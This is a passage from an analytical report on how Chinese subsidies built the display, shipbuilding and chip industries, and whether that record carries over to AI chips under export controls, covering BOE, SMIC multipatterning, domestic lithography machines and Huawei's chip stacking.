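Local governments bought shares in BOE's factories and usually planned to sell the shares to BOE later. BOE designed and built its 10.5-generation factory in Hefei but at first owned only 8.33 percent of it. *China's BOE to Spend Almost USD1 Billion to Hike Stake* (Wang, 2022) reports that BOE agreed at the end of 2022 to pay the city's fund 6.9 billion yuan for another 28.3 percent. The factory had lost 2.7 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, and the city's share of the loss, in proportion to its stake, was about 2.5 billion.

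The city thus took most of the risk during the years when a new factory usually loses money. Private investors would probably have refused that risk or asked for a much larger share of later profits. Shi (2023), a student thesis at NYU Shanghai, examines this way of investing, known in China as the Hefei model.

Such support matters because depreciation, the cost of the factory spread over its years of use, makes up 30 to 40 percent of the cost of an LCD panel, according to *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?*, a 2024 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. If the state paid for 50 to 70 percent of a factory without requiring repayment, a panel would cost 15 to 28 percent less. Halving the electricity bill at Huawei's Horinger data center saves about 4 percent. The display subsidies had a much larger effect because they went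 to the largest cost.

### Why estimates of the subsidies differ

The lowest figure for BOE's subsidies, which covers those the company disclosed, is $3.9 billion from 2010 to 2021, or about $325 million a year. In 2023 BOE disclosed 3.8 billion yuan in subsidies, about 2 percent of its revenue but more than its profit of 2.5 billion yuan.

Other estimates give the share of factory costs that the state covers. Nellis, a Reuters reporter, cites 50 to 70 percent from *Displays are the New Batteries*, a report by the American firm Pamir Consulting. ITIF gives the same range in almost the same words, so the two probably share a source. Barry Young, who heads an OLED industry association, puts the share at up to 75 percent in Display Daily's *China vs. South Korea Engaged in Asynchronous OLED Display War*. The highest figure comes from the Harvard professor Willy Shih, whom ITIF cites as saying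 that local support covers up to 85 percent.

For the two factories in the table, the size of the subsidy depends on what counts as one. Local governments covered about 30 percent of the cost by buying shares. If the loans came from state-owned banks, as most large loans in China do, the state provided 68 percent of the money in Chengdu and 78 percent in Chongqing. Both figures are close to the estimates by Pamir and Young, but they include loans that BOE has to repay and shares that it has to buy back at least in part.

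State loans to BOE and cities' investments in it are subsidies only to the extent that private lenders and investors would not have offered the same terms. BOE's debt had reached 118 billion yuan by 2019. If state banks charged it two percentage points less than the market rate, the discount would be worth about 2.4 billion yuan ($350 million) a year, roughly as much as the disclosed subsidies. The subsidy in the cities' investments is harder to estimate because it depends on what their shares eventually earn. Beijing made money on its early investment.

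The true subsidy is therefore probably several times the disclosed amount but well below the 50 to 75 percent of factory costs that the larger estimates imply.

Shih also reports that a 6.7-inch OLED phone screen costs about $62 to make in South Korea, including $28 for materials, while Chinese suppliers have charged $20 to $23. He concludes that they could charge so little only by ignoring the cost of capital. But their price was below the Korean cost of materials alone, so ignoring capital costs cannot explain the whole gap. Chinese companies must also have had cheaper materials, made a simpler screen or sold at a loss.

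### China's share of the market

China made practically no LCDs in 2004 and 72 percent of the world's supply in 2024, according to ITIF. Over the same period, South Korea's share fell from 36 to 4 percent, Japan's from 22 to 4 and Taiwan's from 38 to 22. China's share seems to have leveled off since. *Chinese companies lead display innovation at CES 2026* (Zhu, 2026) reports that mainland China has about 70 percent of LCD production capacity, and cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that China will have about 75 percent of capacity for all displays by 2028.

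In OLED, the answer depends on the measure.

| OLED measure | Period | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium panels shipped | 2023 | 62.3% | 36.6% |
| Small and medium panels shipped | First quarter of 2024 | 48.2% | 50.5% |
| Revenue | First half of 2025 | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Panels shipped | First half of 2026 | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| Revenue | First half of 2026 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
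| Phone panels shipped | Third quarter of 2026 | 58.7% | 41.3% |

ITIF bases its claim that China makes more than half of the world's OLED screens on the second row, which covers a single quarter and excludes televisions. In ITIF's list of shares by company, Samsung and LG together have 58.5 percent. The figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from South Korea's display industry association, as reported in EconoTimes' *South Korea Retakes OLED Shipment Lead as Revenue Share Reaches 68.3%* (2026) and 金融界's *上半年韩国OLED出货量全球占比为50.1%，时隔两年重回第一* (2026). The last row is from UBI Research, which had Chinese companies ahead in phone screens one quarter earlier.

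China and South Korea now ship about the same number of panels, but the average Korean panel sells for about 2.1 times as much, so South Korea earns more than twice the revenue. Its share of revenue has risen three years in a row. Korean panels sell for more partly because South Korea makes most of the large television panels and partly because its panels are better.

### The step up to OLED

The hardest step in making an OLED screen is depositing the material that emits the light. A machine heats the material in a vacuum until it evaporates, and the vapor settles on the glass through a fine metal mask, a thin sheet full of tiny holes. If the mask sags, the material lands in the wrong place. According to LG Display figures reported in *中 OLED 공세 거세진다…삼성은 '8.6세대'·LG는 '공정 혁신' 맞불* (권, 2026), only about 40 percent of the material is used, and masks and the defects they cause can cost tens of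 millions of dollars a year for a single panel model.

Samsung began mass production of OLED phone screens in 2007. A decade later, most of the best evaporation machines for making these screens came from one Japanese company, Canon Tokki, which could build only a handful a year and sold most of them to Samsung. There was no ban like the one on EUV machines for chips, so the main obstacle for Chinese companies seems to have been the wait for machines. LCD equipment was easier to get. The American machine maker Applied Materials (2016) announced that BOE had ordered several of its systems for the 10.5-generation factory.

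BOE opened a small OLED test line in 2011 and made its first prototype in 2013. Its first big OLED factory, in Chengdu, began mass production in 2017. Zhang Yu, a senior vice president at BOE, told Bloomberg that the company could have collapsed under its debts if OLED had not become a commercial product within three years. MacroPolo's *Samsung vs. BOE* puts the cost of the OLED push at more than $10 billion, mostly state borrowing, at a time when Samsung had over 90 percent of OLED phone screen sales.

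Having the machines did not make BOE as good as Samsung. Panel makers keep their yields (the share of panels that work) secret, but their customers' choices give some indication:

- In 2019, two years after it opened, the Chengdu factory ran at nearly 70 percent of its designed capacity.
- Apple approved BOE as an iPhone supplier in 2021, four years after mass production began.
- In 2024 Chinese OLED screens still went mainly into Chinese phones and Apple's cheaper models, because their quality and yields were lower than those of Korean screens. ITIF put Chinese products at most 18 months behind Korean ones.
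- In October 2026 the industry still expected the gap in yield and quality to take a long time to close, according to 권.

The yield gap has therefore lasted at least nine years, although it has narrowed.

BOE no longer has to wait for machines. Both it and Samsung have built 8.6-generation lines, whose larger glass sheets suit laptop screens. BOE's 63 billion yuan line in Chengdu began deliveries to customers in June 2026, and Samsung's started mass production in July. Only China and South Korea have such lines (China Daily, 2026). But uniform quality is harder to achieve on laptop panels because they are larger than phone panels, and 권 cautions that the start of production does not show that BOE can compete on cost.

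*China's OLED expansion narrows South Korea's auto, IT panel lead* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Samsung and LG still lead in phones and televisions, but their room to grow in laptops and cars is shrinking. They also have a near-monopoly on OLED panels for computer monitors, where a Chinese share first appeared in market data in 2026, according to 반 (2026), in *[단독] 한국 독점해온 OLED 모니터 시장에 뛰어든 중국… K디스플레이는 ‘기술장벽’으로 응수*. Counterpoint expects China's OLED capacity to pass South Korea's in 2029.

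Local governments are still paying for this expansion. Visionox, a smaller Chinese OLED maker, lost $225 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Hefei has since raised its stake from 11.5 to 31.9 percent for $412 million, according to OLED-Info's *The goverment of Hefei invests $412 million in Visionox*. Two of the city's investment companies were also due to own 80 percent of Visionox's new 55 billion yuan factory, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Visionox Jumps by Limit*.

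### Bought and stolen technology

Subsidies paid for the factories, but BOE also needed to know how to run them. It got much of this knowledge openly, by buying the Korean company Hydis. Hydis later went bankrupt, and its unions accused BOE of stripping it of technology first. BOE blamed the unions for the bankruptcy.

The evidence of theft is strongest for OLED. ITIF reports that in 2023 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a dozen people at the equipment supplier Toptec for leaking technology to BOE. The next year a Korean court sentenced a former Samsung engineer to six years in prison for passing on OLED secrets worth 340 billion won. ITIF converts this to $24.5 million, but the correct figure is about ten times that.

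Samsung took BOE to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports made with stolen trade secrets. In July 2025 a judge there found that BOE had misappropriated four of the five groups of secrets at issue and recommended keeping the resulting panels out of the United States for 14 years and 8 months, according to the commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Review in Part* (2025). The commission let the finding of theft stand but decided to review whether the theft had hurt an American industry.

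Samsung and BOE settled in November 2025, before the U.S. International Trade Commission had decided their case. The Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026) closed the case in January without a ban. BOE agreed to pay royalties, according to OLED-Info's *Samsung Display and BOE ended their long OLED IP battle*.

The secrets concerned the manufacturing process, as ITIF's *Comments to the US International Trade Commission* emphasizes, so they may well have saved BOE years of experiments. But they did not bring its yields up to Samsung's, and they cannot explain its lead in LCDs, which it gained while its OLED business was still small.

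### What explains the rise

Some accounts attribute the growth of China's display industry mainly to rivals' retreat. Samsung gave up LCDs for the more profitable OLEDs, and Japanese companies stopped investing in the largest LCD factories around 2010. ITIF blames Chinese subsidies for driving competitors out. That is plausible for later exits, including Sharp's 2024 decision to close its largest LCD factory, but it doesn't explain Japan's earlier pullback well, because BOE's first Hefei factory opened only in 2010. South Korea and Taiwan, which already had about three quarters of the market in 2004, probably did more to push Japan out.

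Scale also helped. Chinese display makers quadrupled their capacity between 2015 and 2022, and they had large customers at home, such as the television makers TCL and Hisense and the phone maker Huawei. But scale and the later exits resulted partly from the subsidies. Without Hefei's money, a company with one profitable year in four probably would not have built a new factory in 2009.

But subsidies alone were not enough. Wisconsin offered the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn large tax breaks and subsidies for an LCD factory, which was never built as planned. The US Commerce Department blamed a global glut, labor costs and a lack of nearby suppliers such as glassmakers. China had those suppliers by then because its earlier factories had attracted them.

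The economics consultancy NERA, apparently hired by BOE, objects that the United States, South Korea, Japan and India also subsidize displays, and that Chinese companies compete hard with one another. Young refused to endorse its study. He argues that nobody else can match subsidies of up to 75 percent, and that China's three big LCD makers steer prices by running factories below capacity when demand is weak. If he is right, the three companies have avoided the kind of price war that has hurt solar companies.

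No study of displays compares subsidized cities with similar unsubsidized ones, as the NBER study did for solar, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgment. Most likely, the industry needed subsidies to expand as quickly and as much as it did, and needed purchased technology and foreign machines to expand at all. Theft probably shortened the second step, the move to OLED.

Even with this support, catching up was slow. BOE took 15 years after buying Hydis to lead in LCDs. In OLED, Chinese companies caught up in the number of panels 13 years after BOE's test line opened, but after 15 years they still earn less than a third of the revenue.

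### Calls for an American response

ITIF and Pamir Consulting both want the United States to respond, mainly because its weapons depend on displays. Pamir recommends tariffs, incentives for domestic production, and limits on Chinese companies' access to American capital and technology. ITIF supported the import ban on BOE's panels. It also proposes a research institute for next-generation displays and a working group with South Korea on supply chains and unfair trade practices. It concedes that rebuilding an American display industry would require an industrial policy on China's scale, which it considers unlikely.

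## Does the solar and display record carry over to advanced chips?

Subsidies helped Chinese companies lead the world market in solar panels and LCDs. Whether they can do the same for AI chips depends on how similar the industries are, especially in electricity's share of the product's cost, access to foreign machines, how fast the leading companies improve, and customers' willingness to accept a cheaper but weaker product.

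China has also subsidized chips, both the most advanced ones and older ones (28 nm and larger) used in cars, appliances and power grids.

| | Solar panels | Displays | Older-generation chips | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of cost | Over 40% for polysilicon, small for the last steps | Small beside the cost of the factory | Small beside the cost of the factory | Small in manufacturing, about 8% of the yearly cost in use |
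| Foreign machines | Open to any buyer | Open for LCDs, long waits for OLEDs | Mostly available | Best machines off limits |
| Leaders' pace | Slow | LCD leaders left, OLED leaders kept improving | Leaders moved on to newer chips | Fast |
| Cheaper, weaker product | Acceptable | Acceptable in cheaper devices | Acceptable if it meets the specification | Acceptable for some work, partly for lack of alternatives |

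### The four conditions

Of the three industries, only solar has a production step, making polysilicon, in which cheap power can decide who wins. In displays and chips, the machines cost far more than the power to run them. An immersion DUV machine, the kind that prints China's best chips, costs nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Spread over five years, that is nearly $18 million a year. Even if the machine drew a megawatt around the clock, its electricity would cost only about $0.8 million a year at China's average industrial price. Electricity matters more in running AI chips than in making them, but it still makes up only about 8 percent of the yearly cost at Huawei's Horinger data center.

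China succeeded in displays even though electricity is a small part of their cost. Subsidies can therefore build such an industry, but the money has to go to something other than power.

Solar and display companies could buy any machine they wanted, though display companies had to wait for OLED equipment. Makers of older-generation chips have nearly the same access. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and can still buy some immersion models under Dutch controls. But Chinese companies cannot buy the EUV machines needed for AI chips, and the controls also cover advanced tools for depositing, etching and measuring the layers of a chip.

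The leaders' pace of improvement differs even more. Between 2018 and 2024 the average Chinese solar cell became about 2.6 percent more efficient each year, so a new factory could sell the same design for years. In LCDs the Korean and Japanese leaders stopped investing, and in older-generation chips the leaders put their money into newer nodes, so the technology that Chinese firms had to match hardly changed. OLED makers kept improving, which is one reason BOE still trails Samsung in quality. Nvidia is improving faster than any of them. The peak arithmetic speed of its best chip rose about 2.5-fold between the H100 of 2022 and the B300 of 2025, or roughly 36 percent a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip, measured with 4-bit numbers, to widen from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027.

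AI chips are harder to sell on price than solar panels or displays. Customers buy solar panels by the watt, and a slightly less efficient panel only takes up more space. Chinese OLED screens found buyers in cheaper phones. The average car contains over 1,700 chips, and the carmaker needs each one to meet a specification but gains little if it exceeds it. In 2022 Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $16,000, against $44,000 for an H100, and delivered the same arithmetic per dollar. Yet Epoch AI found that more than 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. This is partly because Ascend chips were in short supply, but a low price per chip also does not make up for weaker software or for the extra buildings and network links that a larger number of slower chips requires.

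Solar meets all four conditions, LCDs and older-generation chips meet three, and AI chips fully meet none.

### Three rounds of the national chip fund

China subsidizes its chip industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The fund buys shares in chip companies, much as the city of Hefei bought shares in BOE's factories.

| Round | Year | Capital |
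|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion) |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

Provinces and cities added much more. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, puts state-led investment in chips at more than $150 billion between 2014 and 2024. That is about three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS Act. If the fund invests its whole third round in chips, the total will reach nearly $200 billion.

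The money has changed the market for older-generation chips. Chinese companies' share of world capacity for making older-generation processors and controllers rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Over that period their capacity grew more than four times as fast as world demand, which resembles the start of the solar glut. SMIC became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker in early 2024, with 6 percent of the industry's revenue.

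Standard memory followed a similar path. CXMT, which makes working memory for computers and phones, and YMTC, which makes flash storage, were both founded in 2016. Epoch AI's figures imply that CXMT will start about 330,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers until Washington restricted sales in 2022. TrendForce reports that it is now moving toward factories with mostly Chinese machines. Standard memory suits latecomers because chips that follow the industry standard are interchangeable, so buyers mainly compare price and reliability.

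The same policy also produced expensive failures. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017, planned a 128 billion yuan (about $18 billion) factory for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Its founders had no experience in chipmaking, although they hired a former research chief of TSMC to run it. The money ran out in 2020, the local government took over, and HSMC dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, the state-backed group behind YMTC, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. HSMC's failure is better evidence of careless local officials than of the difficulty of chipmaking, but when dozens of cities compete to pay for factories, some of the money will go to companies like it.

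Official targets are a poor guide to results. A 2015 roadmap projected that Chinese companies would supply half of the chips used in China by 2020, but they supplied 16.6 percent. It projected the same share for chipmaking equipment by 2020, but their share was still 16 percent in late 2024. Analysts cited by Blaugher and colleagues considered these goals unrealistic from the start.

The stall at the most advanced nodes is a better test, because SMIC makes both old and new chips with money from the same fund. SMIC began 14 nm production at the end of 2019, about four years after TSMC started its comparable 16 nm process. SMIC could buy nearly all the machines it needed at the time, because 14 nm chips do not require EUV. The leaders' head start therefore accounts for this gap, which predates the main controls.

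The gap has since grown. TSMC began 5 nm production in 2020 and now makes 2 nm chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade, which would put it about ten years behind TSMC by 2030. Epoch estimates that Huawei's finished chips lag by only three to four years, because Huawei can put more silicon into each package.

Subsidies also achieve less against rivals as large as TSMC, whose 2025 revenue of $122 billion was about four fifths of what the Chinese state had invested in chips over the previous decade.

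### Chip subsidies, learning and ships

If chipmakers learned quickly from their own production, subsidizing weak chips now would make good chips cheaper later. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), another NBER working paper, examines this using historical records, software that reads policy documents, and an economic model of chip production. It finds that subsidies are the main form of government support for chips everywhere, and that China's are not exceptional relative to the size of its market.

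Preliminary estimates by Goldberg and colleagues suggest that learning by doing in chips is real but smaller than people commonly believe, and that much of it crosses borders. Knowledge spreads when a chip designer works with factories in several countries, or when companies license technology to one another. The researchers stress that companies choose to share this knowledge and can withhold it.

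Export controls weaken the case for repeating the solar policy in advanced chips. A subsidy can pay for more production at home, but the controls cut Chinese factories off from much of the learning that comes from abroad. TSMC is no longer allowed to make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and American citizens need a license to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Chinese makers of older-generation chips have kept more of these contacts, which probably helps explain why they did better.

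China's shipbuilding subsidies worked but cost too much. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, used data on individual Chinese shipyards from 1998 to 2014 and a model of how yards enter the industry, invest, produce and leave. They found that the policy greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but also led to low returns, many small yards, idle capacity and lower ship prices worldwide.

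The Cato Institute's *Industrial Policy Implementation*, a brief by the same economists, puts the support from 2006 to 2013 at 624 billion yuan ($96 billion). About 69 percent of it helped new yards enter the industry, for example through cheap land. In an earlier summary on VoxEU, they estimated that the policy raised investment by 270 percent and China's market share by 40 percent, with three quarters of that gain coming at the expense of foreign rivals.

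The three economists consider subsidies for new entrants wasteful. They find that production and investment subsidies did better, and would have done better still if the state had favored efficient shipyards and spent more in slumps. BOE's 2009 expansion fits that advice, while HSMC was a wasteful entrant.

China's shipyards show that high costs need not stop the country from winning market share. But an inefficient subsidy was enough there because the yards could get every essential machine. They could buy engines and steel on the open market, and their customers accepted ordinary ships at a low price.

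### How SMIC makes 5 to 7 nm-class chips

The missing machine in AI chips is the one for EUV lithography. The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

> Narrowest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ aperture

The aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and reaches an aperture of 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A standard EUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and has an aperture of 0.33. The formula gives about 43 nm for DUV and 12 nm for EUV. "7 nm" is the name of a chip generation, and the finest lines on those chips are roughly 20 nm wide.

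SMIC gets around the limit with multipatterning. Engineers can print every other line, etch those lines into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in the gaps with a second exposure. Or they can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two thinner lines in its place. Repeating these steps gives still finer lines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says SMIC made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML, and calls the method a stopgap.

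Each additional exposure takes time on a scarce machine. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, so a machine can finish a layer that needs three exposures on only 110 wafers an hour. Each exposure must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, or neighboring lines touch and the chip fails. If 30 additional steps each succeeded 99 percent of the time, only 74 percent of the chips would survive.

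Large chips suffer most from defects, because a speck of dust that ruins one chip out of many small ones ruins a bigger share of the large ones. A simple formula describes this:

> Share of working dies = e^(−defects per area × die area)

A die is a single piece of processed silicon. Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip as an example and assumes that 70 percent of its dies work. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies. The last column gives the probability that both dies in a stack of two work, which matters because Huawei plans to stack dies.

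| Die | Area | Working dies | Both dies in a stack work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 18% | 3% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 mm² | 12% | Under 2% |

Actual yields are probably higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. But the lower yield of larger dies explains why Huawei used smaller dies for the 950 than for the 910C, many of whose dies came from TSMC. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

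SMIC also packs transistors less densely. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. If SMIC's yield is 50 percent and TSMC's is 90 percent, SMIC needs about 3.6 times as much silicon for the same number of working transistors. SMIC's next process should be about 20 percent denser, at 137 million. Nvidia plans to stack two layers of much denser circuits in its Feynman chips by 2028, for the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter.

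Beijing can pay for the wasted silicon, and Epoch AI thinks chips with such low yields need state support to be viable. Money does less to raise output, because each added exposure and each failed die reduces the number of good chips a factory can make with a fixed number of DUV machines. SMIC cannot simply order more of the best machines.

### Progress in domestic lithography machines

China is trying to build the missing machines itself and has got further than most outsiders expected. *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* (The Information, July 2026) reports that a state-backed Shanghai company has started making immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has absorbed engineers from the state-owned SMEE and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. It plans to build about five machines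 in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong will test. The machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multipatterning, as SMIC's ASML machines do.

Even if Aishengna meets both targets, 25 machines would equal only about a seventh of the number of DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024. ASML installs about 130 immersion machines a year. The Chinese design also resembles an ASML model from 2008, and many of its key parts come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the main Chinese machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which supplies them only to ASML. China's domestic machine therefore still depends on foreign parts that Washington and its allies could try to cut off.

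The EUV effort is more ambitious. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, and that Huawei was coordinating a program of more than 3,000 researchers. The machine produces EUV light, but according to James it had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, and TrendForce reported in September that it had yet to make a working chip.

The engineers salvaged parts from older machines and bought others through middlemen. Former ASML employees helped, and people on the project told Reuters it would have been nearly impossible without them. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* names the machine's mirrors as one of the main hurdles. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors, which only Zeiss can make well enough.

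In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented another EUV light source. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and expects mass production in three to five years. The source delivers 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so exposing one at a fortieth of the power takes about 40 times as long. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method.

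Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. He notes that China announced another lithography machine a few years ago, and that nothing has been heard of its use in mass production (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). SMEE's record supports this caution. The company was founded in 2002 to build a domestic DUV machine and completed a 90 nm prototype in 2011, but it has sold hardly any of the 90 nm machines.

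Forecasts of when China will succeed differ widely:

| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's target, per Reuters | | Working chips by 2028 |
| People on the EUV project, per Reuters | | Working chips by 2030 |
| UBS, per TrendForce | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Commercial 7 nm production in 2032–2038 | Commercial 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |

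Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters predicting different milestones. A laboratory machine could produce a few working chips many years before a factory uses such machines profitably. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but its customers did not start commercial production with EUV until 2019.

The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when China could produce 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines. Commercial EUV development began in 1997 and led to 5 nm production 23 years later, in 2020. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort, dated to either 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. The Shenzhen prototype also resembles ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5 nm production, so a second estimate is 2037 to 2039.

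China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. It already knows which approaches worked, such as making EUV light from tin droplets instead of xenon. It can hire ASML's former engineers, Chinese spies have repeatedly hacked the company, and the state will fund suppliers that have no commercial reason to invest. AI may also speed up the software and simulations. But ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, some of which led the world in their fields before EUV existed. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that even older DUV machines need.

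The late 2030s estimate for commercial Chinese EUV is rough because it rests on ASML's history alone. But to reach commercial EUV by 2030, China would have to get there from its prototype in five years, which took ASML at least twelve. Domestic DUV machines will probably come much sooner and matter more this decade, since they would let SMIC and CXMT expand without ASML's machines.

### Stacking circuits with LogicFolding

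Huawei's other answer is LogicFolding, in which two layers of processor circuits face each other, connected by thousands of tiny copper pads. Signals travel a short distance between the layers instead of crossing the chip on long wires. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, is 54 percent denser than its predecessor, uses 41 percent less power and runs 13 percent faster. Part of the gain may come from other design changes.

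Export controls do little to stop the first step. Most of the machines for aligning and joining two layers are outside the controls, and China is strong in packaging, the assembly of finished chips. YMTC already joins memory wafers in the same way. Orders suggest Chinese companies are preparing for this step. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

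AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Yields would also be lower. At the defect rate assumed in the yield table, about half of the stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only an eighth of those with Ascend 950 dies. Testing each die before joining it would avoid some of this waste, but companies that bond whole wafers cannot do that.

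Huawei therefore plans to improve the technique on phones first and to use it in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, though Epoch AI thinks the result would still have worse power efficiency, yield and cost than a true 1.4 nm chip. Reaching that density probably takes three or more layers, and the controls do cover some of the machines needed to make them. Nvidia plans to start stacking its own, denser circuits in 2028.

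If LogicFolding's stacking works, cheap electricity would become more useful to Huawei, though not until the 2030s. Its chips would have many transistors but need more power than rival chips, and China could supply that power.

### The protected market

Supporters of the view that controls backfire argue that Chinese AI chip companies have a home market without foreign competition, which solar and display companies lacked. Early solar companies had to sell abroad, and BOE had to win customers from Samsung and LG. Huawei's customers can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing discourages them from buying the weaker ones.

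The effect is clearest among makers of chipmaking machines. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers rarely used domestic equipment because foreign machines gave better results. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine. According to James, Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases has since risen from about 10 percent to 35 percent in three years, above Beijing's target of 30 percent. It passed 40 percent for etching and deposition. Naura, the largest Chinese supplier, became the fifth-largest in the world in 2025. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required new factory capacity to use at least half domestic equipment, so chipmakers will buy even mediocre domestic machines.

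ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument in October about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to the leading Chinese chipmakers and stop ASML from servicing the ones they have. He said the bill would speed up China's own development (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, since it expects to make about 20 percent of its sales in China this year, but the growth of Chinese equipment makers suggests that Dassen has a point.

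A protected market helps most when an industry lacks customers. Chinese equipment makers did, which explains why they have grown so fast. Protection helps Huawei's AI chips less because they already sell out. Their bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and good lithography, and more loyal customers do not directly produce either. In the same data, lithography machines, the most important equipment for making AI chips, had a domestic share of only 18 percent, most of it for older chips and packaging.

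Protection can also keep weak companies alive. In March the heads of several leading chip companies described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*. The merger behind Aishengna looks like a response. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, calls the push for domestic chips a "giant bet" that the technology can compete and that China's AI development will not suffer in the meantime.

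The argument therefore seems right about chipmaking equipment and could prove right about AI chips over ten years or more. For the rest of this decade, the protected market mostly means that Chinese AI companies pay more for weaker chips.

### Evidence that the analogy is starting to hold

Several developments would show that AI chips are beginning to follow the path of solar panels and LCDs:

- **Domestic DUV machines in regular production.** James suggests watching for wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027. The AI Futures Project also thinks that purchases by chipmakers tell more than announcements do.
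- **An EUV machine that exposes wafers before 2028.** Commercial use would still be years away, but it would mean that China is moving faster than ASML did.
- **Large dies with good yields.** If Huawei went back to dies of 600 mm² or more from SMIC, it would suggest that SMIC has cut its defect rate substantially.
- **A folded AI chip before 2030.** An early Ascend with LogicFolding, sold in large numbers, would show that stacking works at high power.
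- **Free choice.** If Beijing let in H200s without limits and Chinese companies kept buying Ascend chips for training, those chips would no longer depend on protection.

Huawei's prices have so far not fallen as solar's did. Solar prices fell by about 28 percent with each doubling of total production. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and will have made 2.5 million by the end of 2026, which is more than three doublings. At solar's rate, computing on them should now cost over 60 percent less. But the 910C costs about $27,000 per H100e, including its share of the CloudMatrix system, and the newer 950DT costs at least $40,000 per H100e, even at Epoch's low price of $20,000 per chip.

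The comparison is unfair to Huawei because the measure excludes the 950DT's faster memory and because scarcity keeps prices above production costs. But that scarcity also makes chips different from solar, since Huawei's suppliers cannot yet expand the way Chinese solar factories did, which made panels far cheaper than expected.

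## What does this mean for the effectiveness of the controls?

Chinese AI chips will probably stay scarce for the rest of this decade, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Whether the controls are working depends on their aim, and American officials and analysts have given several.

### What the controls are for

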